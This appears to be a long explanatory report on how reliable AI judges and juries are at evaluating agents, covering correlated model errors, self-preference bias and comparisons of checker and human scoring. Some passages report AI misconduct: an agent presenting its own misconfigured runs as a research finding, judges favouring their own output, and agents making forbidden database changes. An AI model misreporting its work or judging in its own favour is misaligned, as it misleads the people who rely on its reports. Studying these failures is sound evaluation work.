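Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and related AI systems, published between 2022 and 2026. Caban reports that 26 gave no chance-corrected statistic, but the true count seems to be 31, since the breakdown lists another five papers that gave only raw percentage agreement. Eleven used a statistic that didn't fit their design, such as one that ignores the order of a rating scale. Two chose a suitable statistic but didn't explain how to interpret it, and the remaining 11 met Caban's standard.

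These figures don't show how common the problem is across the field, because Caban picked the papers by hand to cover different kinds of failure. Some of the 26 also had little to report. τ-bench and SWE-bench, for example, score agents with programs, so no second juror could disagree.

Caban also tested the survey's reliability by having three AI models code all 55 papers. Caban and the models reached an alpha of 0.83 on which statistic each paper reported, which can be read directly from the paper. Alpha was only 0.55 on whether the statistic was suitable, which requires judgment, and the four raters' estimates of the share of papers with a problem ranged from 61% to 84%.

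Caban proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company deploys a system. The 0.67 comes from Krippendorff's guidance, but the other two are Caban's own, and no experiment shows that an alpha of 0.80 makes deployment decisions sound. Caban warns that people could treat meeting the thresholds as a formality. James also cites researchers who consider fixed cut-offs too rigid for subjective work.

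A minimum alpha makes most sense when jurors are supposed to apply the same standard. If the shop is measuring how customers' tastes differ, an alpha of 0.30 may be accurate. Replacing jurors until alpha reached 0.80 would only hide the fact that some customers dislike the letters.

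## When can a jury agree and still be wrong?

Five jurors may all pass a letter because it is good, or because they all missed the same mistake. Kappa and alpha measure only agreement between jurors, so they can't distinguish these cases. The usual argument for trusting a majority depends on jurors making different mistakes, but AI jurors often make the same ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the argument in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them right. If every juror is equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, and their mistakes are independent, then a larger jury's majority is right more often than a smaller one's. Its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. (The jury needs an odd number of members to avoid ties.)

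The theorem requires jurors' mistakes to be independent, meaning that when one juror misjudges a letter, the others are no more likely than usual to misjudge it too. Two good jurors will still give the same verdict on most letters because both are right.

Take five independent jurors who each judge 70% of letters correctly. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right, which has a probability of

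10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four jurors are right. Nine such jurors would reach 90%. The theorem also works in reverse: if each juror were right only 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right 32% of the time, and adding jurors would make it worse.

If the jurors' mistakes aren't independent, the majority can be much more or much less accurate than a single juror. Over 100 letters, five jurors who are each right 70% of the time make 150 mistakes in total. If they all misjudge the same 30 letters, the majority is right on 70, no better than one juror. If the mistakes fall on 50 letters, three to each, the majority is wrong on those 50 and does worse than any single juror. If no more than two jurors misjudge any letter, the majority is always right.

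A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose 25 of the 100 letters contain a fault that most jurors overlook, such as a promise that sounds normal but breaks the refund policy. Each juror judges 85% of the ordinary letters correctly but only 25% of the tricky ones, so each juror's overall accuracy is still 70%. The majority is now right about 76% of the time instead of 84%. More jurors wouldn't help, because a very large jury would get nearly every ordinary letter right and nearly every tricky one wrong, for an accuracy of about 75%.

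The effect is even larger for unanimous verdicts. If the jurors made mistakes independently, all five would be wrong on about 0.2% of letters. In this example, all five are wrong on about 6%.

### The effective number of jurors

To measure how far jurors' mistakes coincide, an evaluator can use the phi coefficient, φ. For two jurors,

φ = (*b* − *e*₁*e*₂) / √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares of letters that each juror gets wrong, and *b* is the share that both get wrong. This is the ordinary correlation between two lists that record a 1 for each mistake and a 0 for each correct verdict. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the jurors misjudge exactly the same letters.

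With *k* jurors and an average φ across all pairs, the effective number of jurors is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The formula has the same form as the earlier one for repeated runs of a task, since a juror who repeats another's mistakes adds as little as a rerun that fails for the same reason. In the example with tricky letters, any two jurors are both wrong on 15.75% of letters, compared with 9% if they were independent. This gives a φ of 0.32 and an effective number of 5/(1 + 4 × 0.32), or about 2.2. As the jury grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, so even a thousand such jurors would be equivalent to only about three independent ones.

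The effective number doesn't determine how accurate the majority is. The jury whose mistakes fall three to a letter has an effective number of 2.3, slightly higher than in the tricky-letter example, yet its majority is right only half the time. So the shop should use the number to test for redundancy and still check the jury's accuracy directly.

### Nine models and about two votes

Kohli calculated the effective number for nine AI models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The correct answer to each question is the one that most of 100 human labellers chose. In two of the datasets, the model reads two sentences and says whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "the kettle was damaged" follows from "the kettle arrived cracked",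 but "the customer was angry" does not. In the third dataset, the model chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses.

Kohli also used 1,000 items from RewardBench, in which the juror chooses the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance. The table shows the results.

| Dataset | Jury's accuracy | Best juror's accuracy | Predicted jury accuracy with independent mistakes | Effective number of jurors |
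|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI (hypotheses) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench (responses) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The jury beat its best member only on MNLI, and by just 0.2 percentage points. The average correlation between models (φ) there was 0.39, which limits a jury of similar models to about 2.6 effective votes, however many models it has. Five of the models provided nearly two effective votes, and the other four added only 0.2.

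All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, although less than one such case would be expected if their mistakes were independent. The models agreed unanimously on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of these. Independent jurors with the same individual accuracy would almost never agree unanimously on a wrong answer. Unanimous answers were still much more accurate than majority answers on questions where the models disagreed, which were right only 63.1% of the time.

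More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference. No weighting can recover the right answer when every juror gives the same wrong one. The Dawid-Skene method lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%, and weighting the models by their accuracy on questions with known answers raised it only to 72.2%. Across the four datasets, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent jurors.

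Using models from different companies didn't help much either. Mistakes were only slightly more similar within a model family than across families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest φ, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9 and reduced accuracy to 69.2%.

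Jurors read only two sentences for each of these questions, while judging an agent's work can involve searching a database or following a long transcript. Jurors' mistakes could be more or less alike on those tasks than they are here. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, although the method works on any jury.

A bigger difficulty is that a human majority decided the "truth" in the first three datasets, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. If 48 people say a sentence follows and 45 say it doesn't, nine models that side with the 45 all count as wrong, though they may just read an ambiguous sentence differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was just as low on RewardBench, where the answers don't come from those votes. It was also only 2.7 on the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

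### Essays, chatbot replies and false claims

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested five jurors on work more like the shop's letter: student essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and conversations. The test used 5,003 pairs of a piece of work and a criterion, all with human marks. Three of the jurors were fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation.

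These two designs made very similar mistakes, though Rao and Callison-Burch had expected them to differ. They checked the three language models' verdicts on Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of work, 84 in all. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if their mistakes were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

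A jury's median verdict was never reliably more accurate than the verdict of its most accurate juror. This remained true when the language models serving as jurors judged a whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time, when they reasoned for longer, and when more expensive models replaced them.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. Where several people had marked the work, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items those people disagreed about. The AI jurors also read rewritten rubrics, which may have left out conventions that the human markers followed. On most of the sets, Jev and the language models gave lower marks than people did. But if the shop wants to predict its manager's decisions, it matters little whether the jurors are careless or just stricter than the manager.

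Plainly false statements leave less room for interpretation. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) changed a number or a name in each of a set of true factual claims. Three small models then judged the true and false versions without looking anything up. The correlation (φ) between the models in accepting the same false claims was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names.

The three models unanimously accepted a false number about 3 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent, and a false name about 18 times as often. These ratios depend on how often each model makes mistakes. If three jurors each accept 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept 0.8% of them, and 18 times that is about 14%. If each accepts 60%, the ratio cannot exceed 3, even if they all accept exactly the same claims.

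When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models trusted reference texts, they found no case in which all three accepted a false claim. This is the best case, because the texts were always relevant and correct. When an ordinary search system chose the references, the models still accepted fewer false claims, but also fewer true ones.

Many evaluators send a piece of work to a person only if the jurors disagree. That rule can't catch a false claim that every juror accepts. Zhou and Lin instead test the jury beforehand on claims they know are false. If the jurors accept the same false claims too often, they check every claim that a majority accepts a second time, against a reference. The shop could similarly write "three working days" in some letters where the policy allows five, then count how many of those letters the whole jury passes.

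### When jurors can't check the work

The three models in JuryProbe probably shared mistakes partly because they lacked the same facts. A juror that doesn't know the refund policy has to judge by whether "three working days" sounds plausible, and it will sound plausible to the other jurors too.

A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, gives a simple account of how a judge can miss a mistake. To mark an answer, the judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the results. If it would have made the same mistake as the writer, it will mark the mistake as correct, as would a person who shared the writer's misconception.

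Even when the evidence is available, judges often miss faults in long pieces of work. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research agents, which search for information and write reports with citations. The researchers planted a single fault in each of a set of existing runs and reports, such as an invented finding, a search that left out one of the user's conditions, or a citation that didn't support the claim. Two people checked each pair to confirm that only the altered version had the fault. An AI judge then scored the two versions separately, and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score.

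| Where the fault was | Number of pairs | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Its use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| The final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

These rates can't be compared directly with a coin toss, because a tie counts as a failure. A judge that gives both versions 4 out of 5 fails that pair, while a judge that gives random marks on a fine scale could pass close to 50% of pairs. The test therefore shows that judges often fail to lower their score for a planted fault, not that they prefer the faulty version.

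The judges did better when they examined one step or passage at a time. Success on faulty reasoning rose from 37% to 56% for GPT-5.4 and from 24% to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This makes sense for faults visible in one place, such as a repeated search. They needed to see the whole piece of work to notice other faults, such as a report gradually drifting off the subject.

*Time to REFLECT* tested judges individually rather than in juries. Its results are still relevant to juries, because a majority vote misses any fault that most jurors overlook. For that kind of work, the shop would probably gain more by giving one juror smaller pieces to check than by showing the whole transcript to four more jurors.

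A long rubric can cause a similar problem. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a response broke a particular rule, then asked again with that rule inside a larger set. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent to try giving a 10-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but none when given the full set.

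When the two verdicts conflicted, the model was almost always more lenient with the larger set. This happened with every model tested, and more often as the set grew, so the different models on a jury would probably all become more lenient. Asking the models to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did. The RAND study described earlier found that reading a whole rubric at once usually worked well, but a jury that seems too generous may still do better with a shorter rubric.

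### Similar training

Developers train their models on similar material, so a common misconception in that material can reach all the models. A developer may also use one model to write or label training examples for another, which then learns some of the first model's habits. The developers of Perplexity's Decider, for instance, used an OpenAI model to label part of its training data, and that model is closely related to one of the jurors in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison. This might explain some of the errors that Decider and that juror share, although Rao and Callison-Burch say they can't separate the possible causes with their data.

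Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a related problem called preference leakage. If an agent's model learned from text that the judge's model wrote, the judge may score the agent higher because its output resembles the judge's own. Outsiders can rarely check for this, because most companies don't disclose their training data. The Decoder reports research which found that AI judges also tend to favour models whose errors resemble their own.

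If similar models make the same mistakes and also accept those mistakes as correct when judging, a jury can agree on an agent's wrong answer. The risk is greatest when the jury's models are closely related to the agent's.

### Preference for one's own work

A model may also favour its own answers, but this is hard to measure because a good model's answers may really be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions and two other models mark every answer out of 10. They treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their average marks were within 0.25 points of each other.

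Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. Yang and colleagues showed it each pair twice, once in each order, and counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They also counted how often it chose a given answer both times when both answers came from other models. Their measure of self-preference is the difference between the two rates.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, compared with 43% for other models' answers, a bias of 31 percentage points towards itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time, compared with 42% for other models' answers, a bias of 23 points against itself.

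Models that judged well could still be biased for or against their own answers. Thirteen of the models picked the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points and four were biased against themselves by more than 8. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference, although Tech Times reports that greater capability may make the bias worse.

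The measurement depends on the two models that marked the answers. Their rankings agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.66), although their judgments of which answers were equal matched human experts' judgments about 80% of the time on deliberately close cases. If both models undervalued something LongCat does well, a fair preference for LongCat's answers would look like bias.

*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026) reports a smaller effect. Garg asked models trained to have different characters to judge the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family.

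The two findings are compatible. In Yang and colleagues' results, self-preference averages less than 2 points across all 20 models because large biases in opposite directions nearly cancel. The shop therefore can't tell from a small average whether the particular model it wants to use is fair. The studies' setups also differed, with Garg studying stories and trained characters, and Yang and colleagues using ordinary questions and existing models.

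Self-preference may have several causes. Tech Times explains that models tend to give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, and a model's own writing usually is. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both the style of an answer and the judge's later training affect the bias. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. They had each model choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices.

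A mixed jury, such as the Panel of LLM Evaluators, is well suited to countering this bias because the jurors' preferences differ and no single one controls the vote. The shop can also leave out any juror built on the same model as the agent. Neither method works against a bias that all the jurors share.

### Length, order and confident style

How an answer is presented can affect every juror in the same way. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. Recasting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed GPT-4o's choice between two answers in 39.4% of cases, and changing an answer's length did so in 36.6%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. If they aren't, an agent that writes long, neatly formatted letters could win over the whole jury without getting more refunds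 right.

The effect of order is easier to deal with. Some models tend to choose the first answer they read, or the last. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the small model Llama-3.2-3B almost never chose the same answer after the order changed. The shop can show each pair in both orders and count only the choices that stay the same. Order can't affect a judge that scores one letter at a time, but length and tone still can.

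A confident or polite tone can also hide a mistake, as with the wrongly cancelled airline reservation. *Beyond the Surface* lists authority and sentiment among the biases that its method did not remove. The shop could test for this by writing a plain version and a confident version of a letter, with the same facts in both, and checking whether the jury scores them differently.

### What a jury is still good for

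Kohli's comparison with the best juror is demanding. On MNLI, the nine models were right between 64.4% and 71.8% of the time, and averaged 67.5%. The jury scored 72.0%, 4.5 points above that average, so the shop would have done better with the jury than with a model picked at random. The Panel of LLM Evaluators slightly beat its best member in most of its tests.

The best juror is also hard to identify beforehand. It was the small model Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. If the shop's staff label 100 letters and one juror gets 72 right, the Wilson interval for that juror's accuracy runs from about 63% to 80%, wide enough to cover the true accuracy of all nine of Kohli's models. Testing every juror on the same letters gives a somewhat more precise comparison, but with only 100 labels the shop could still easily pick the wrong one.

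Labels are more useful when the differences are large. On SNLI, the best juror beat the jury by 6.5 points, and a few hundred labelled questions would probably have been enough to detect the gap. Labels can also identify a juror that makes the jury worse. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's jury raised the jury's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other models also raised it.

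A jury's disagreements can also be useful, because they show where the majority is more likely to be wrong. In Kohli's test, the majority was wrong on 37% of the questions that divided the models and on 9% of the others. If the shop's staff have time to read only some of the letters, the ones that divide the jury are a good place to start. They should also read a sample of the letters the jury passed unanimously, because the shop has no other warning of errors in those.

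### Do human juries escape the problem?

Kohli estimated the effective number of human jurors by drawing ten of the 100 labels people had given each question. Those ten labels were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The nine AI models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, so the human juries provided roughly twice as much independent information.

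This simulation draws labels at random, which resembles choosing strangers from a large crowd. No fixed group of ten people judged all the questions. The shop's jurors would be colleagues who learned the job from the same manager and may discuss difficult letters, so their mistakes could be more alike than strangers' mistakes.

The comparison also favours people because the correct answer is whatever most of them said. If 90 of the 100 people share a misconception, it becomes the official answer, and any model that disagrees is marked wrong. The simulation therefore can't detect errors that nearly everyone makes, which are the ones that matter most here.

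Panels of people can also agree and still be wrong. Panels of engineers approved the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI re-examined those tasks only after a strong model kept failing them. Like the trusted references in JuryProbe, the model's failures provided new evidence, which helped where more opinions of the same kind might not have.

Even so, one person could add a lot to an AI jury. With Kohli's average φ of 0.39, adding a sixth model to a jury of five raises its effective number of independent votes by less than 0.1. Adding a person whose mistakes were unrelated to the models' could raise it by up to 1. Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI judges agree more with one another than with human marks, which suggests that people see the work differently. But in a simple majority vote, if all five models made the same mistake on a letter, they would outvote the person.

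## What happens when the same work is scored both ways?

Scoring the same runs with a checker and with human or AI judges usually gives two different accuracy figures. Either method can be stricter. In a study of bug fixes, people rejected much of the code that had passed a benchmark's tests. In a study of customer service, an AI judge passed nearly everything that a database check had failed.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

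In the projects behind SWE-bench Verified, a bug fix enters the software only if a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, reads and merges it. In March 2026, the AI research organisation METR compared this standard with the benchmark's hidden tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Most of the patches had passed the tests.

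The patches came from five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The maintainers could accept a patch or ask for changes, and they gave their main reason whenever they didn't accept one. For its main result, METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests.

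Maintainers sometimes refuse good work, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted scores were about 35 points below. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of their patches, or 33% after the adjustment.

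The adjustment is based on a small sample. The Wilson interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true figure were 54% and grow to about 29 if it were 80%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches from their own projects, which would make 68% too high and the gap too large.

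Maintainers may have rejected some patches over small finishing touches, so METR tried an easier standard. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing patches that had passed the tests: the patch didn't properly fix the bug, it broke other code, or it worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its patch passed without properly fixing the bug. More of Claude Opus 4's refused patches had only style problems. GPT-5's code was substantially less tidy than the Claude models'.

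Some of the 24 points are errors by the benchmark's own standard, because the checker passed patches that leave the bug in place. The rest come from a difference in what counts as success, since the tests were not designed to measure style and will pass a clumsy patch that works.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a programmer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments, and better instructions might prevent many of the style problems. The models are also old, and the gap could be larger or smaller for newer ones. The review was slightly artificial too. Maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, although they knew the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, which helped the AI models.

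The choice of standard also changes how capable a model seems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if tests score its work, but on tasks of only about 8 minutes if maintainers decide whether to accept it. Both figures are rough because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths. There is weaker evidence that maintainer acceptance is also rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year, but that difference mostly disappears among models that were the best available when they came out.

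### How often do the tests reject good code?

METR tested its assumption about failed patches by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid patches on only one issue. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark seems to contradict this, since it found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, mostly tests that reject correct fixes.

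The samples explain much of the difference. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and weren't chosen at random or for being suspicious. METR's sample is also so small that its rate of 3.7% (one issue in 27) has a Wilson interval from under 1% to 18%, which includes OpenAI's rate of 16% (82 in 500).

The two groups also counted different things, since OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests were unfair, while METR's maintainers asked whether a patch deserved to be merged. If the hidden tests require a function name that the task never mentions, and an agent's patch uses another name and also fails to fix the bug, OpenAI would count a faulty task, but METR would count a correct rejection by the tests. Maintainers are also hard to please, so they may have refused some patches that did fix the bug.

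Both findings can therefore be right. METR reports that allowing for its 3.7% rate hardly changes the main result. But if maintainers would have merged 18% of the failed patches, a rate near the top of the interval, the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 13.

### A polite conversation and a wrong database

In Im's comparison, the program was stricter than the judge. Two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench 12 times, which gave 2,160 runs. In three-quarters of the runs, an added AI safeguard reviewed changes to the database before the agent made them. Im then scored every run in four ways:

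- **State scoring** compared the final database and the required actions with the reference answer.
- **An AI judge**, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript twice and passed the run if either reading was favourable.
- **The same judge with the policy** also received the company's full rules.
- **A simple rule** checked only whether the agent had changed the database when the task called for a change, and left it alone otherwise. It ignored what the change was.

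The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that state scoring failed, and it failed only 17 of the runs that state scoring passed. The agents' accuracy would be 53% by state scoring and 96% by the judge's scoring.

The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but because it passes almost everything, it would do so about 90% of the time by chance. Chance also accounts for most of its 56.2% agreement with state scoring. With pass rates of 53% for state scoring and 96% for the judge, random verdicts would match 53% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.07. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raw agreement often makes AI judges look better than they are. Across 21 judges, raw agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 39 percentage points on one benchmark, 24 on another and 10 on a third.

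To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the automatic scores, then settled their disagreements in a meeting. The table compares each method with their labels on whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs, and the false passes and false fails are shares of all runs. I added GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge that Im tried on the labelled runs.

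| Method | Agreed with people | False passes | False fails | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 of 11 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0 of 11 |

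The last column covers cases like the wrongly cancelled airline reservation, in which the agent changed the database when it should have made no changes. All 11 come from the 120 labelled runs, not the full 2,160. Im had shortened long transcripts for GPT-4.1 mini, but giving it the complete ones made little difference. It then passed 10 of the 11 cases without the policy and all 11 with it. Eleven cases are too few to give a precise rate, and the Wilson interval for 10 out of 11 is 62% to 98%.

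The simple rule's perfect record in that column means little, because Im counted a case only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, which is what the rule looks for. The rule did less well on the 53 runs in which Im and the colleague found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, including runs where it made the right kind of change with the wrong details. The rule failed 24 of these runs, state scoring 40 and GPT-4.1 mini only 8.

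The policy document hardly affected the weaker judge, but it made the stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, far too strict. Sol failed 40 of the 55 runs that people considered correct in every respect when it had the policy, and 11 when it didn't. An evaluator can't assume that AI judges are lenient, or that more information will make them more accurate.

A failure can look like good service. In one retail run, the agent tried to make a legitimate change to a customer's order, but the safeguard kept blocking it because the safeguard's software had cut off the part of the record that showed the order's status. State scoring failed the run because the order was unchanged, but the judge passed it after reading a polite conversation.

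State scoring made mistakes too, failing 9 of the 55 fully correct runs. It also misses some broken rules. In a study of the same airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, cited by Im, 8% to 17% of the agents' database changes broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

The human labels are also a form of jury scoring, by two people who worked at the same company, one of whom ran the study. They agreed fairly well on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (a kappa of 0.69), but much less on whether it had followed the policy (0.31), even after a meeting to clarify the criteria. None of the automatic methods predicted the policy labels better than answering "compliant" every time, so the study can't show which method is best at detecting policy violations.

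### What a single judge shows about juries

Im tested the judges one at a time, but the results still limit how many forbidden changes a jury of them could have passed. Given complete transcripts and no policy, GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes, GPT-4.1 passed 9 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 must have passed at least 8 of the same changes, so a majority vote of the three would also have passed at least 8, more than Sol did alone. A jury that required all three to approve would have passed at most 6.

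All three models come from OpenAI. A jury that included people, or had tools to look up the reservation, might have caught more errors. The shop can conclude that a majority of similar AI jurors may miss a wrong refund, but not that every jury would.

AI judges can do much better on other work. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), where agents design software specifications, two human reviewers checked 28 responses against 852 criteria in total. The reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% of the criteria, and a single AI judgment agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time on average. Using the majority of nine AI judgments raised that average by only about one point, with 92.4% agreement with one reviewer and 89.7% with the other.

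The difference from Im's results may come partly from what the judge has to check. When the judge scores a specification, a criterion can name something the document should contain, but to catch a forbidden cancellation, the judge has to notice that a pleasant conversation ended in an action the airline doesn't allow.

### Similar benchmark scores, different work

Epoch AI's comparison is less direct because its two scores cover the same models on different tasks. One is its Capabilities Index, which summarises results from many benchmarks, and the other comes from grading the models by hand on Epoch's own work.

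The October round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Stewart, each of the six models received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, then had one attempt with no human help. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the index, but they tied at 65% on Epoch's work.

In November the reverse happened. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the index, where, according to Stewart, Fable had set a record of 174. But Hong reports that Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work, 17 points below Fable. A company choosing between them on the index alone would have no reason to expect such a gap.

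Some of the gap could be luck. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models typically varied by 30 points from task to task, the average difference would have a standard error of about 9 points. A gap of 17 points would then be only suggestive. The gap also reflects one employer's standards, and a company that does other work might prefer GPT-6.2 Astra.

An example from the October round shows what hand grading can add. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that looked for a completed experiment and correct arithmetic could easily have passed this report, but a researcher could see that the conclusion was wrong.

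An AI jury might not have been a good substitute for Epoch's staff. In the November round, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

### Which errors does each method catch?

For the shop, the database check is better at catching a refund on the toaster or a refund that never happened. It compares records, so a warm and confident letter can't change the result. It also catches small errors that a juror might miss in a long transcript, such as a refund of $36 instead of $40.

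A jury can catch faults that the reference answer doesn't cover, such as a letter that blames the customer, and can accept good work that the checker rejects, such as a refund made in two payments. It can do either only if the jurors see the evidence and understand it. METR's maintainers knew their own projects well, which probably helped them find bugs that the tests had missed.

When the methods disagree, the shop can't settle the matter by always believing the same one. Im's figures allow a rough estimate of how often that would go wrong. State scoring and GPT-4.1 mini disagreed on 43.8% of the runs. Each verdict was a pass or a fail, so one of them matched the human label in every disagreement. Overall, state scoring matched the labels 23.4 percentage points more often, so it must have been right in

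(43.8 + 23.4) / 2 = 33.6%

of all runs while the judge was wrong. The judge was right in the other 10.2%. Believing state scoring every time would therefore have been the better bet, but it would have been wrong in almost a quarter of the disagreements.

The odds would be different for another judge or another kind of work. In METR's study, the people who disagreed with the tests were experts, and they often had good reasons. But the same experts rejected 32% of the human-written patches their projects had already merged, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad.

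Both methods can also pass a run that the agent handled badly. In Im's study, 52.6% of the runs passed both state scoring and the judge, but by the human labels, the agent had mishandled the customer's request in about one in eight of those.

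## Should accuracy come first in a decision to deploy?

Once the shop has an accuracy figure it trusts, it still has to decide how much that figure should count. Someone who thinks that accuracy should come first could mean any of these:

- Accuracy outranks everything else. The shop chooses the most accurate agent and considers other qualities only to break a tie.
- Accuracy is a minimum. The shop rejects every agent below a certain level, such as 90%, and chooses among the rest on other grounds.
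- Accuracy is one factor among several. A less accurate agent can still win if it is cheaper or makes less harmful mistakes.

### The best case for each view

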